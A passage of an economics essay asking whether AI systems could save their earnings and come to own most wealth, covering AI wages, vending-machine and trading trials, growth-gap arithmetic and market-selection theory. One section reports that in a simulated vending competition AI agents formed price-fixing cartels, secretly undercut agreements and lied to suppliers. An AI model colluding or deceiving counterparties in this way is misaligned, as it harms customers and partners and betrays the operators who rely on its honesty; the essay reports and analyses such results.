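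That ratio gives a rough idea of what an AI system could save. Say a claims checker with some advantage over its rivals earns $3 an hour, costs $1 an hour to run and works around the clock for two years. Its share of the training bill, at another $1 an hour, is $17,520.

If the system pays the developer everything it earns above its running costs, it saves nothing, and the developer's owners have $2 an hour to invest. If the developer takes half of its net income, the system keeps $1 an hour, or $8,760 a year. If the training bill is an ordinary debt without interest, the system can repay it in the first year and keep $17,520 in the second. But a newer model may replace it after twelve months, before it has saved anything. Assadi himself expects each generation of AI systems to become obsolete eventually.

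Filan was more comfortable with something like a 10 per cent tax on AI wages. The AI system would keep more, but at a wage of $3 an hour the developer would get only 30 cents towards the $1 cost of training. The tax would cover that cost only at a wage of $10, ten times the running cost, and free copying would soon push the wage below that. If competition has already lowered the wage to $2, the combined cost of running and training, nothing is left to divide under any of these arrangements.

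Filan objected that a developer who could make an AI system willingly give away its money could presumably make it do anything else, so property rights would add little protection. Assadi replied that the values of AI systems would drift over generations as people chose which ones to make and copy, and that property rights would matter once training no longer guaranteed good behaviour.

If he is right about both stages, AI systems would hand over their pay in the early years, when it most exceeds their costs. The first systems inclined to keep their pay would arrive later, after rivals have had more time to enter the market. They would also start with far less capital than the developers' shareholders, who would have been investing the pay handed over earlier.

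### Shops and vending machines

AI systems have already run a few small businesses, with mixed results. The first well-known trial was Project Vend in the spring of 2025, when Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to the instructions quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius owned a vending machine, was to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance dropped below zero.

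The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes how Claudius picked the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs handled the stock. Over about a month the business shrank from roughly $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and set up a service for advance orders, but it also gave discounts freely and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

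Anthropic published a second phase in December 2025, using Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It added shops in New York and London and gave Claudius an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, to put more pressure on it to perform. Claudius could also now collect payment before placing an order, which protected it from customers who might not pay. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the business became profitable and weeks of negative margins grew rare. The Decoder also reports that direct discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half after Seymour Cash arrived, although the arrangement had problems of its own.

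The improvement came from both better models and better business procedures, and the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. A positive margin on snacks also doesn't show that the shop covered its running costs, which include the computing time of several AI agents and the wages of the people who filled the shelves. The main customers were employees of the company that makes Claude. Claudius's instructions described it as the owner, but the shop's earnings belonged to the companies behind it.

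Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated version that lets researchers compare models. In the second edition, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent manages one vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries go missing and customers demand refunds. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. It goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of fees.

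The newest published results come from a competitive version in July 2026. Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. If each agent began with the usual $500, Opus 5 ended the simulated year with about 22 times its starting money.

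It did so partly by cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then undercut it, and Opus 5 made price agreements while secretly charging less. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports that in separate tests, Claude Fable 5 did poorly overall but formed price-fixing cartels in most runs.

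These contests bear on Hanson's condition that the workers be too numerous to conspire. With three sellers, the models tried to conspire almost at once, but the agreements collapsed because sellers could profit by undercutting each other. A cartel would be even harder to hold together in a market with thousands of sellers. An agent that cheats under a pseudonym for one year also avoids the damage that cheating might do to its reputation over ten years.

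The winning balance is weak evidence of what AI systems would earn if anyone could run copies of them, because nobody else could open a machine on that street. In an open market, any operator who saw Opus 5 earning $11,000 a year from a vending machine could rent the same model and put another machine beside it. The agents also couldn't expand to more machines, so the 22-fold gain doesn't show how fast an AI system's wealth would grow.

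Running costs could also use up much of the money. A standard run of Vending-Bench 2 produces 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, and its instructions set the price at $100 per million, so the bill would be $6,000 to $10,000. A balance of $11,182 would be an impressive surplus if that bill had already been paid. If not, paying it would leave about $1,200 to $5,200, from which the starting capital must still be subtracted. The token price is an assumption of the test, and lowering it would change the result more than a better pricing strategy could.

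Andon Labs has moved on to real shops, with AI agents called Luna and Mona. Distill Intelligence reports that Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $5,000) in sales, closed business deals and hosted events, including one that lost money in exchange for publicity. These sales don't show that Mona made a profit. Claudius also sold goods in its first trial in 2025 but lost money overall.

### Trading contests and donated tokens

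Trading would be a quicker way for an AI system to build capital, since it needs no shop or customers. The best-known public contest was Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1 in October and November 2025. Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures. After a little over two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22 per cent and a DeepSeek model had made a small gain. The other four had lost money, and GPT-5 had lost more than half its stake. The gains and losses belonged to Nof1, which had supplied the capital.

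Luck alone could easily produce a 22 per cent gain in two weeks. If six traders with no skill place unrelated bets, and their accounts typically end up 17 per cent above or below where they started, the luckiest of the six will finish about 22 per cent ahead on average. Accounts that trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money can swing by much more than 17 per cent. To show skill, a model would have to beat a simple benchmark over many separate periods, after trading fees and computing costs.

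Even a skilled model would face Hanson's problem. If its advantage comes from the model itself, anyone who can rent the same model can make the same trades, and those trades move the price until the opportunity disappears. Private data or faster market access might protect the profit for longer, but much of it would then go to whoever controlled the data or the connection.

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey ran on the social network X, became wealthy on paper without any trading skill. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October someone else created a joke cryptocurrency, GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts, and people sent tokens to a wallet associated with it. The bot promoted GOAT, the price rose sharply, and the tokens in the wallet were soon worth more than $1 million.

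The bot's fame was part of the reason, and a rival could not copy that just by running the same model. But most of the fortune came from donated coins that had risen in price. Its paper value also overstated what anyone could have spent, because selling a large holding of a joke currency drives the price down. Ayrey controlled the wallet, so by the practical test of who can collect the returns, the money was his to direct.

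## How fast differences in saving and returns would shift ownership

Even if the million dollars in Truth Terminal's wallet had belonged to the bot, it would have been about one part in 500 million of the world's private wealth. AI-owned capital could start that small and still become most of the total, because a group whose wealth keeps growing faster than everyone else's eventually overtakes them, however little it starts with. How long that takes depends mainly on the difference between the two groups' growth rates.

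### The growth-gap rule

Let A be the wealth that AI systems own and H the wealth that humans own. If A grows at rate a and H grows at rate h, then after t years

A/H = (starting A / starting H) × e^((a − h) × t)

The ratio grows at the growth gap, a − h, whatever the two rates are separately. AI systems own half of everything when the ratio reaches 1, and solving for t gives

years to half = ln(starting H / starting A) / (a − h)

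The natural logarithm, ln, rises slowly. It goes up by only about 2.3 each time the number inside it becomes ten times larger.

The wealth bands in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) add up to about $518 trillion at the end of 2025. They cover 56 markets, which UBS believes hold over 92 per cent of the world's wealth, so the full total could be as high as $563 trillion. A round $500 trillion is close enough here, since using the higher figure would add six years to the longest time in the table below and less than two years to any of the others.

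| Growth gap per year | Years to half, from $1 billion against $500 trillion | Years to half, from 1 per cent of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 656 | 230 |
| 10 percentage points | 131 | 46 |
| 50 percentage points | 26 | 9 |
| 100 percentage points | 13 | 5 |

These numbers are arithmetic, not forecasts. They hold only if the gap stays the same for the whole period, which is more than six centuries in the top row.

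The size of the gap matters far more than the size of the initial fortune. With a gap of 10 points, starting with $10 billion instead of $1 billion would bring forward the date when AI systems hold half of all wealth by 23 years, while doubling the gap would bring it forward by 66. Starting with Truth Terminal's $1 million, reaching half would take 200 years at the 10-point gap. The shift would also be hard to see for most of that time. At 10 points, AI systems that began with $1 billion would take 85 years to reach 1 per cent of all wealth and only another 46 to reach half.

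The rule uses continuously compounded rates, which treat interest as being added at every moment. Using annual rates instead makes little difference when the gap is small, but it can throw the result off by years when the gap is large. If human wealth stayed constant and AI-owned wealth doubled every year, the annual rates would differ by 100 points, and AI-owned wealth would take 19 years to reach half of the total, not the 13 that the rule gives for a 100-point gap. If human wealth doubled every year and AI-owned wealth tripled, the annual rates would also differ by 100 points, but reaching half would take 32 years.

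Wealth can grow much faster in one large group than in another, though such gaps may not last. UBS estimates that emerging markets held 8.4 per cent of global wealth in 2000 and 28.8 per cent in 2022. The growth-gap rule implies that their wealth grew almost 7 percentage points a year faster than that of richer countries. If that trend had continued, emerging markets would have held half of global wealth by about 2036. Their share has since fallen to 26.2 per cent, which UBS attributes to growth rates levelling off as these economies mature.

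Human wealth also grows. UBS reports that private wealth rose 10.8 per cent in dollar terms in 2025, more than twice the rate of either of the previous two years, partly because the dollar fell. An AI system that earned 10 per cent that year and spent nothing would have ended it with a smaller share of total wealth.

### What makes the gap

An owner's wealth grows by the return on it, plus any wages, minus whatever the owner spends:

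growth rate = return + (wages − spending) / wealth

If AI systems and humans earn the same return, and wages are left aside, the gap between their wealth growth rates equals the difference in the share of wealth they spend. Suppose humans spend 4 per cent of their wealth each year and AI systems spend 1 per cent on upkeep. The gap is 3 points whether the return is 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and AI systems that start with $1 billion need 437 years to own half of all wealth. An economy that grows ten times faster makes both groups richer sooner but does not by itself bring that date closer.

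The answer changes if people spend a fixed fraction of their income. The pension fund that owns the warehouses earns 8 per cent and pays out three-quarters of it, so it spends 6 per cent of its wealth each year. If the return rose to 80 per cent and the fund still paid out three-quarters, it would spend 60 per cent. The gap in growth rates between the fund and an owner who reinvests everything would widen from 6 percentage points to 60. If all humans behaved like the fund, AI systems that started with $1 billion and saved everything would need 22 years instead of 219.

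For that to happen, the teachers would have to receive $60 million in a year from the same $100 million of capital that used to pay them $6 million. The trustees could instead keep paying out 6 per cent of the fund. Pensions would still grow with the fund, by more than 70 per cent a year, and the gap would stay at 6 points. The size of the gap therefore depends largely on whether people's spending would keep pace with explosive growth in their income.

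People currently pay for most of their consumption from wages. Suppose, for illustration, that the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, of which $60 trillion is paid as wages, and that people consume $75 trillion. Wages cover all but $15 trillion, so people draw only about 3 per cent of their wealth each year. If wages disappeared and consumption stayed the same, they would have to draw more than 14 per cent. The loss of wages alone could therefore open a gap of over ten percentage points between the share of wealth that people spend each year and the share spent by an AI system that consumed almost nothing.

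That gap would close again if the economy grew quickly and people's spending did not. Once human wealth had grown tenfold, spending of $75 trillion would be only 1.4 per cent of it. So the human share might be most at risk during a slow transition, when wages had disappeared but investment income had not yet grown much.

### The most patient saver

In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested that if some people stayed more patient than others, and so kept saving more, the most patient would end up with all the capital and everyone else would live at subsistence. Becker (1980) proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*.

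Patience here means a low discount rate. Someone with a discount rate of 5 per cent values a benefit next year about 5 per cent less than the same benefit today. That person prefers to save when the return is above 5 per cent and to spend savings when it is below.

Suppose one household has a discount rate of 2 per cent and all the others have 5 per cent. At a return of 8 per cent, everybody saves. As capital builds up, the return falls, because each additional machine is less useful than the last. When the return reaches 5 per cent, most households stop saving, but the patient one continues until it is down to 2 per cent. At such a low return the others would rather spend than save, so they use up their capital and live on their wages, and the patient household ends up owning everything.

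Becker's proof requires that households last forever, face no risk, and never change their discount rates. It also requires that they cannot borrow against future wages, which stops the impatient ones from sinking into debt. The constant discount rate is especially important. If people become less patient as they get richer, each group's wealth can settle at a level that the group wants neither to add to nor to draw down, and several groups can go on owning capital.

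An AI system could fill the patient household's role by consistently discounting the future slightly less than the most patient human does, even if it had no special love of wealth. Becker describes where the economy ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. In the simplest models, wealth grows at the return minus the discount rate, so the gap between the growth rates of AI and human wealth equals the difference between their discount rates. If AI systems' discount rate were one percentage point lower than humans', they would take about 1,300 years to go from owning $1 billion to owning half of all wealth.

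A difference in returns can produce the same outcome even when everyone is equally patient. *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality* (Best and Dogra, 2023) models an economy in which households differ only in their starting wealth. Each household divides its time between a job and managing its own capital, and earns a higher return the more time it spends managing. If full-time management adds 5 percentage points to the return, it is worth $50 million a year to someone with $1 billion and $500 to someone with $10,000, so the billionaire chooses to manage capital while the other person takes a job.

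In the long run, the return settles at the level where full-time managers just maintain their wealth. Everyone else earns less and prefers to spend their savings until nothing is left, so a small minority ends up owning all the capital. An outcome in which everyone owns the same amount can also exist, but Best and Dogra show that it is unstable, because adding even a tiny group of rich households starts a shift to the unequal one.

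They also find that narrowing the difference in returns makes long-run inequality worse. If full-time management adds half a percentage point to returns instead of five, it is worthwhile only for a much larger fortune, so the few remaining owners have to be much richer. Cheaper financial services have a similar effect in their model.

In Best and Dogra's model, which is not about AI, humans have to give up a salary to manage capital full-time, so only the rich do it. An AI system would suit this role well because it can run many copies, so it could manage a small fortune without giving up other work. But a human who hired the same system would earn about the same return.

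The evidence that rich people earn more on their wealth is mixed. Best and Dogra cite Norwegian data in which richer households earn higher returns even within the same class of asset, and Swedish data in which the difference is largely a reward for taking more risk. A small advantage would also shift ownership slowly. If AI systems earned half a percentage point more per year than other owners, they would need about 2,600 years to turn $1 billion into half of all wealth.

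### What full automation adds

In Becker's economy, the households that lose all their capital still earn wages. Trammell and Patel forecast in December 2025 that, in a world where wages are a negligible part of income, the richest and most patient people or their heirs will eventually own approximately everything.

Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because capital would substitute for labour more easily.

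The test is whether the total income from capital rises or falls when there is more of it. Suppose all the warehouses in a country are worth $100 million and return 8 per cent, so their owners earn $8 million. The owners then double the number of warehouses, but there are no more people to staff them. If the return drops to 3 per cent, the owners earn $6 million on $200 million of capital, so their saving has reduced their income. Economists call capital and labour gross complements in this case. If robots can staff the new warehouses and the return falls only to 6 per cent, the owners earn $12 million, and capital and labour are gross substitutes.

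Trammell and Patel have good evidence that capital and labour were complements in the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital was not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. The share of income going to capital in rich countries has also stayed between 20 and 40 per cent while the amount of capital grew enormously. This evidence cannot show how capital would behave once machines could do every job, so for that case Trammell and Patel rely on their argument that robots can work with other robots.

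The biggest savers can come to own all the capital even if it doesn't replace labour, as the patient household does in Becker's model, where capital and labour are complements. The degree to which capital replaces labour determines how much income those owners receive. Someone who owned all the capital today would receive around 40 per cent of the world's income, and everyone else would share the other 60 per cent as wages. After full automation, the owner of all the capital would receive nearly all the income.

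Full automation would also stop people from building up capital out of wages. Young people now save from their wages, so new owners of capital keep appearing. In an automated world, Trammell and Patel write, anyone who squandered a fortune could essentially never recover it, and neither could their heirs. Even under the conditions in which they expect income inequality to stabilise, they suggest a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

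But under full automation, impatient owners could keep getting richer even as their share of capital fell. In Becker's economy they lose their capital because saving drives the return below their discount rate. If the return instead stays at 30 per cent, the wealth of a group with a discount rate of 5 per cent still grows by 25 per cent a year, while that of a group with a discount rate of 2 per cent grows by 28 per cent. After 20 years the impatient group would have almost 150 times its original wealth. If the patient group consisted of AI systems that started with $1 billion against the impatient group's $500 trillion, its share would have risen from 0.0002 per cent to less than 0.0004 per cent.

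Zvi accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises and calls it basic math, but he objects to the premise that humans would keep holding most of the capital. He thinks the best returns would go to AI systems instructed to seek them, so AI systems allowed to own capital would end up with all of it. If AI systems do earn or save more than humans, the math supports a shift of ownership toward them. It gives little indication of when this would happen, and Trammell and Patel explicitly make no claim about when full automation will come or how long the growth afterwards will last.

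The larger shares in Trammell and Patel's forecast would appear only if the growth lasted, and they mention that scarce natural resources would eventually stop it. Natural resources now account for no more than about 5 per cent of income, but they presume this share would rise towards 100 per cent as solar panels and robot factories filled the world. The return on making more robots would then fall, and most income would go to the owners of land and energy, as in the scarce-asset cases that Song and Epoch AI describe.

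### Whether owners stop wanting more

Imas told Patel that beyond some point, most people gain little from more wealth or consumption. He said Patel's story would be totally right if someone wanted to accumulate wealth for its own sake, but preferences don't usually work that way. People typically build fortunes partly to be admired, and then they buy things.

Trammell answered that people who always want more capital have a reason to save more than people who reach a point where they have enough, and so will eventually own most of the wealth. His example was someone who wants to explore the universe and enlarge their own mind to the size of a galaxy.

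He also qualified Patel's claim that AI systems with a taste for human company would accumulate less. He compared one person who wants a human therapist with another who is happy to talk to an AI. If the value of extra wealth falls equally quickly for both, they have the same reason to put off spending, and neither's wealth should grow faster than the other's. An AI system that loved ballet could therefore accumulate capital as fast as one that loved computing power, as long as it was equally willing to delay spending.

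A standard formula in economics shows how much satiation could matter. For someone who lives off capital and plans ahead,

growth rate of wealth = (return − discount rate) / θ

where θ measures how quickly the person satiates. If θ is 1, becoming 1 per cent richer makes the next dollar worth 1 per cent less to its owner. If θ is 2, it makes the next dollar worth 2 per cent less. The table gives humans a θ of 2, AI systems a θ of 1, and both a discount rate of 2 per cent.

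| Return | Human wealth grows by | AI-owned wealth grows by | Growth gap | Years to half from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 3% | 1.5 points | 875 |
| 30% | 14% | 28% | 14 points | 94 |
| 100% | 49% | 98% | 49 points | 27 |

In this example, a high return speeds up the shift even though both groups earn it and are equally patient. The humans know they will soon be so rich that another dollar will hardly matter to them, so they spend more now. At a return of 100 per cent, they spend 51 per cent of their wealth each year, while the AI systems spend 2 per cent.

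People seem unlikely to spend half of a vast fortune every year. Someone with $1 billion who never wanted to spend more than $20 million a year would spend 2 per cent of the fortune at first. With a return of 30 per cent, the fortune would reach almost $13 billion after ten years, and $20 million would be less than 0.2 per cent of it. A billionaire with nothing left to buy would save nearly everything by default, which would slow the shift to AI ownership unless the billionaire gave the money away.

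Imas relied on a similar point in discussing a widely read scenario by Citrini, in which AI causes a recession because workers lose their pay and the rich do not spend enough to make up for it. He said the economy would shrink only if the rich reached a hard limit on what they wanted to buy and also did not invest the money they had left, which he thought very unlikely. But if the rich normally invest what they do not spend, their wealth keeps growing even when they want nothing more to buy.

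Trammell listed some reasons why a person might never stop wanting more wealth. People who want political or religious influence may have to keep outspending their rivals. A philanthropist who wants as much happiness in the world as possible could always use more wealth to create more happy beings. These motives could lead some people to save as persistently as any AI system.

### Robots that multiply while their price falls

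Imas also objected that returns would fall as capital became plentiful. Data centres earn a great deal now, but if people had all the capital they wanted, the reward for accumulating more would be lower and the rich would consume more instead. Patel replied that returns could hardly be low in an economy that was growing explosively. Trammell answered "yes and no", because the amount of capital can grow very fast while its price, measured in consumption goods, falls even faster.

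He imagined that one robot could turn into 100 robots within a year. Measured in robots, that is a return of about 10,000 per cent. What it is worth to someone who wants to see a ballet depends on how many tickets a robot will buy next year:

1 + return in tickets = robots next year per robot today × (next year's price / this year's price)

Suppose a robot costs 100 ballet tickets today. The number of ballerinas stays the same, so robots may become very cheap compared with tickets.

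| Price of a robot next year | What 100 robots will buy | Return in robots | Return in tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tickets | 1,000 tickets | 9,900% | 900% |
| 2 tickets | 200 tickets | 9,900% | 100% |
| 1.03 tickets | 103 tickets | 9,900% | 3% |
| 0.5 tickets | 50 tickets | 9,900% | −50% |

Someone who gives up 100 tickets to buy a robot may have 100 robots at the end of the year and still be able to buy only 103 tickets with them. If the price of robots falls far enough, the saver loses money even though the number of robots grew a hundredfold. Trammell's example partly supports Imas, since it shows how human savers could earn modest returns even in an economy full of self-copying machines.

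The same calculation applies to AI systems' share of wealth. Suppose they put $1 billion into robots. If their robots multiplied by 100 while the price of a robot fell to 1.03 per cent of its old level, their holdings would be worth $1.03 billion. AI systems might come to own nearly all the robots on Earth while humans, holding land, theatres and houses, still owned nearly all the wealth. The growth-gap rule therefore has to use growth in value, because a count of robots or chips could make the shift look much faster than it was.

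Computing power, which Patel thought AI savers might want most, has behaved like this for decades. He noted that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, while the economist Chad Jones has found that spending on computing has fallen as a share of the economy. Trammell gave a pessimistic description of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months. At that pace the price falls by 37 per cent a year, and anyone storing wealth in chips would have to collect roughly that much in rent to break even. But the pattern may have broken. Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though much better chips now exist, because improved AI models make an hour of computing more valuable.

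Whether robots follow the transistors or the H100 depends largely on how many new uses people find for them. Trammell gave the example of a Mongolian in the distant past who, thinking only of familiar goods, might have predicted that automation would give people all the yurts, yogurt and horse transport they wanted, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead people found new machine-made things to buy, and the share of spending on singers stayed negligible. Trammell expects this to continue, though he said it could go either way. Imas agreed that if the extra robots did new kinds of things, people might keep wanting more and returns might not fall.

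An AI system that wanted computing power for its own sake would not care how many ballet tickets or other human goods a chip could buy. If saving one chip now would give it 100 later, it would save, however low the return looked to a human. Patel asked whether one greedy titan of industry who always wanted more robots would be enough to keep their value up, and Trammell said yes. AI systems could have that effect only once they were rich. If they owned $1 billion out of $500 trillion, their purchases would barely affect prices, and by the growth-gap rule they would hold less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth for about two-thirds of the time it took them to reach half. During that period human demand would set the return, so Imas's objection is strongest when AI-owned capital is smallest.

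After that, purchases by the AI systems themselves could start to support the price of robots and chips. Humans who still owned robots and chips would also profit from the higher price, so if AI systems earned the same return, their wealth would still grow faster than those humans' wealth only if they spent a smaller share of it.

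## Which investors survive in the long run

The growth-gap rule takes each group's growth rate as given. In practice, investors have to guess which assets will pay, and those who guess well take money from those who guess badly. If AI systems forecast better than humans, they could gain wealth share without saving more than humans do. This is an example of what economists call the market selection hypothesis, the idea that markets move wealth toward people who make good decisions.

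The idea was first applied to firms. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces it to Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that realised profits decide which firms last, whatever reasoning or luck produced them. He compared business to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everybody is loafing. Milton Friedman went further in 1953. He argued that businesses that happened to act as if they were maximising profit would gain the resources to expand, so economists could reasonably assume that firms maximise profit. In the 1960s Paul Cootner applied the argument to investors. He expected consistently better forecasters to accumulate wealth until their forecasts set the price.

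Later work on firms partly contradicted Friedman. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm serves its owners best by paying out any cash above a certain level. A firm that does this eventually goes bankrupt, when a long run of losses uses up the cash it kept. Firms that keep more cash serve their owners less well but are more likely to survive. An AI-run firm that kept all its profit might therefore outlast one run in its shareholders' interest.

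### Betting for growth

Suppose an investor can bet again and again on an event that has a 60 per cent chance of happening, at even odds. A win pays $1 for every $1 staked, and a loss costs the stake. If the investor always stakes a fraction f of current wealth, then over many bets

growth per bet = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

| Stake | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth per bet | $100 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
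|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $450 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $749 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | $78 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.4% | $3.34 |
| 100% | 20% | ruin | $0 |

Staking 20 per cent gives the fastest growth. Economists call this growth-optimal betting, or the Kelly rule, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly. An investor who stakes 50 per cent at the same favourable odds still loses nearly everything, because a win and a loss together turn $100 into $75.

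The average gain keeps rising with the stake because it includes a few enormous fortunes. Someone who stakes everything ten times has a 99.4 per cent chance of ending with nothing and a 0.6 per cent chance of ending with 1,024 times the original sum. An AI system that wanted the highest possible average wealth would stake everything every time and almost certainly go broke, while one that cared only about something else, such as ballet, would get steadily richer if it staked 20 per cent. Patel's savers therefore need a sound rule for risk as well as a desire for wealth.

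Investors who stake everything on each bet can do well as a group for a while. If a million AI systems each staked everything on a separate bet every round, about 6,000 would remain after ten rounds, and the group would have about six times its original wealth. After 30 rounds, probably none would remain. If the million were copies of one model that all placed the same bet, a single loss would ruin them all.

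Still, the Kelly rule is not right for everybody. In *A Numerical Study on the Evolution of Portfolio Rules*, Caldarelli, Piccioni and Sciubba recall an objection by the economists Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson that it is contradictory to tell rational investors to pursue a goal that may not be their own. The rule predicts who ends up rich, but a cautious person may have good reasons to stake less than it prescribes.

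### Patience and accurate beliefs

In a market, the odds depend on what other investors think. Two kinds of ticket can illustrate a simple case from *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006). A yes ticket pays $1 if an event happens, and a no ticket pays $1 if it doesn't. Investors divide their money between the tickets according to their beliefs, which is again the Kelly bet. Someone who thinks the chance is 60 per cent puts 60 per cent of their money into yes tickets and the rest into no tickets. If each ticket costs 50 cents, $100 becomes $120 if the event happens and $80 if it doesn't.

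Suppose two investors start with equal wealth. One correctly thinks the chance is 60 per cent, and the other thinks it is 50 per cent. The price of a yes ticket is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 55 cents. The ratio of the accurate investor's wealth to the other's rises by 20 per cent when the event happens and falls by 20 per cent when it doesn't. In the long run, this ratio grows by 2.0 per cent a round. As the accurate investor gets richer, the price moves toward 60 cents.

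Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this reasoning to complete markets, where investors can trade a claim on every possible outcome. Sandroni proved that if investors are equally patient and some of them have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive. Blume and Easley showed that in general survival depends on patience and beliefs together. When beliefs are fixed and each round is independent of the last, one number combines the two:

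survival index = ln(discount factor) − error in beliefs

A discount factor of 0.98 corresponds to a discount rate of about 2 per cent. For an event with true chance p and believed chance b,

error = p × ln(p/b) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

The error is zero when the belief is right and grows more than proportionally as the belief moves away from the truth. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that their consumption tends to zero. The table applies the index to an event that has a 60 per cent chance of happening each year.

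| Investor | Discount factor | Believed chance | Error | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and accurate | 0.98 | 60% | 0 | −0.020 |
| Patient, slightly wrong | 0.98 | 50% | 0.020 | −0.040 |
| Impatient and accurate | 0.95 | 60% | 0 | −0.051 |
| Patient, badly wrong | 0.98 | 40% | 0.081 | −0.101 |

Among investors with accurate beliefs, a discount factor of 0.98 gives an advantage of 0.031 a year over one of 0.95. An error of about 12 percentage points cancels that advantage. If the true chance is 60 per cent, a patient investor who puts it at 48 or 72 per cent would roughly tie with an impatient one who knows it. Smaller errors leave the patient investor ahead. If only the impatient, accurate investor and the patient, slightly wrong one were in the market, the patient one would end up with everything and the yes ticket would stay at 50 cents for ever.

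Errors matter more when bets are frequent. If a similar event occurred on each of 250 trading days a year, the advantage in patience would still be 0.031 a year, but the error would reduce the investor's returns 250 times. An error of less than one percentage point would then be enough to cancel the advantage.

Risk aversion mattered in the betting example but does not appear in the index, because Blume and Easley assume that every investor will pay almost anything to avoid having nothing to consume. So nobody in their economy stakes everything on one outcome, and what investors sell depends on their beliefs. An investor who is sure that the chance of a yes is 50 per cent thinks a long history with 60 per cent yes results is practically impossible, and sells claims on it cheaply. An investor with accurate beliefs buys those claims and owns them when that history happens.

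*Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems, which states a more general condition for vanishing that allows for different discount factors and for learning. The simple index above has a separate short proof that uses little more than the law of large numbers.

### Growing economies

Blume and Easley's proof also requires that total consumption in the economy never exceed a fixed limit. They note that their conclusions may fail if the limit rises too quickly, as it might after full automation. Kogan, Ross and colleagues show that the market selection hypothesis holds if either the economy's resources or investors' relative risk aversion stays within a limit, but that it cannot be extended much beyond these two cases.

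Where an economy keeps growing, attitudes to risk can help decide who survives. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, derives an index that combines accuracy, patience and risk aversion, with the signs reversed so that the investor with the lowest index wins. The savings formula with θ gives a simplified version without risk or mistakes. In standard models θ measures both how quickly someone satiates and how much that person dislikes risk. An investor's wealth keeps pace with an economy growing at rate g only if

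return = discount rate + θ × g

In the long run, the investors who need the lowest return gain share. Suppose humans have a discount rate of 2 per cent and a θ of 2, while AI systems are less patient, with a discount rate of 4 per cent, but have a θ of 1. If the economy grows by 1 per cent a year, humans need a return of 4 per cent and AI systems need 5 per cent, so humans gain share. At 3 per cent growth, humans need 8 per cent and AI systems need 7 per cent, so AI systems gain share. At 30 per cent growth, humans need 62 per cent and AI systems need 34 per cent. Rapid growth would thus favour owners with a low θ, who satiate slowly, over owners who are more patient but satiate faster.

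Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, likewise finds that the less risk-averse investor survives in a growing economy. In his model, an investor who wrongly dismisses a useful public signal as noise can also outlast one who trusts it too much.

Investors with wrong beliefs can survive in Yan's model too. If investors' preferences differ even slightly, one whose beliefs stay far from the truth may come to dominate the market. If their preferences are the same, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose out, but when Yan put realistic numbers into the model, this selection was "excessively slow".

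### Why poor investors persist

Real markets are incomplete because investors can't buy a claim on every possible event. Blume and Easley give an example in which this lets investors with inaccurate beliefs win. Optimists overrate an asset and bid up its price. Accurate investors see that it now offers a poor return, so they sensibly save less and consume more, while the optimists keep saving and eventually own nearly everything. AI systems that overrated computing power might come to own the stock of chips in the same way, as long as their mistake made them save.

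Economists call people who trade on worthless information noise traders. Bradford De Long and three colleagues showed in 1990 that noise traders can earn higher average returns than rational investors by taking more risk. But a high average return doesn't guarantee survival, as the example of the all-in gambler shows. In 1991 the same economists argued that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market, but they held prices fixed. Blume and Easley object that once such traders became rich, prices would reflect their errors, and rational investors might profit from those errors.

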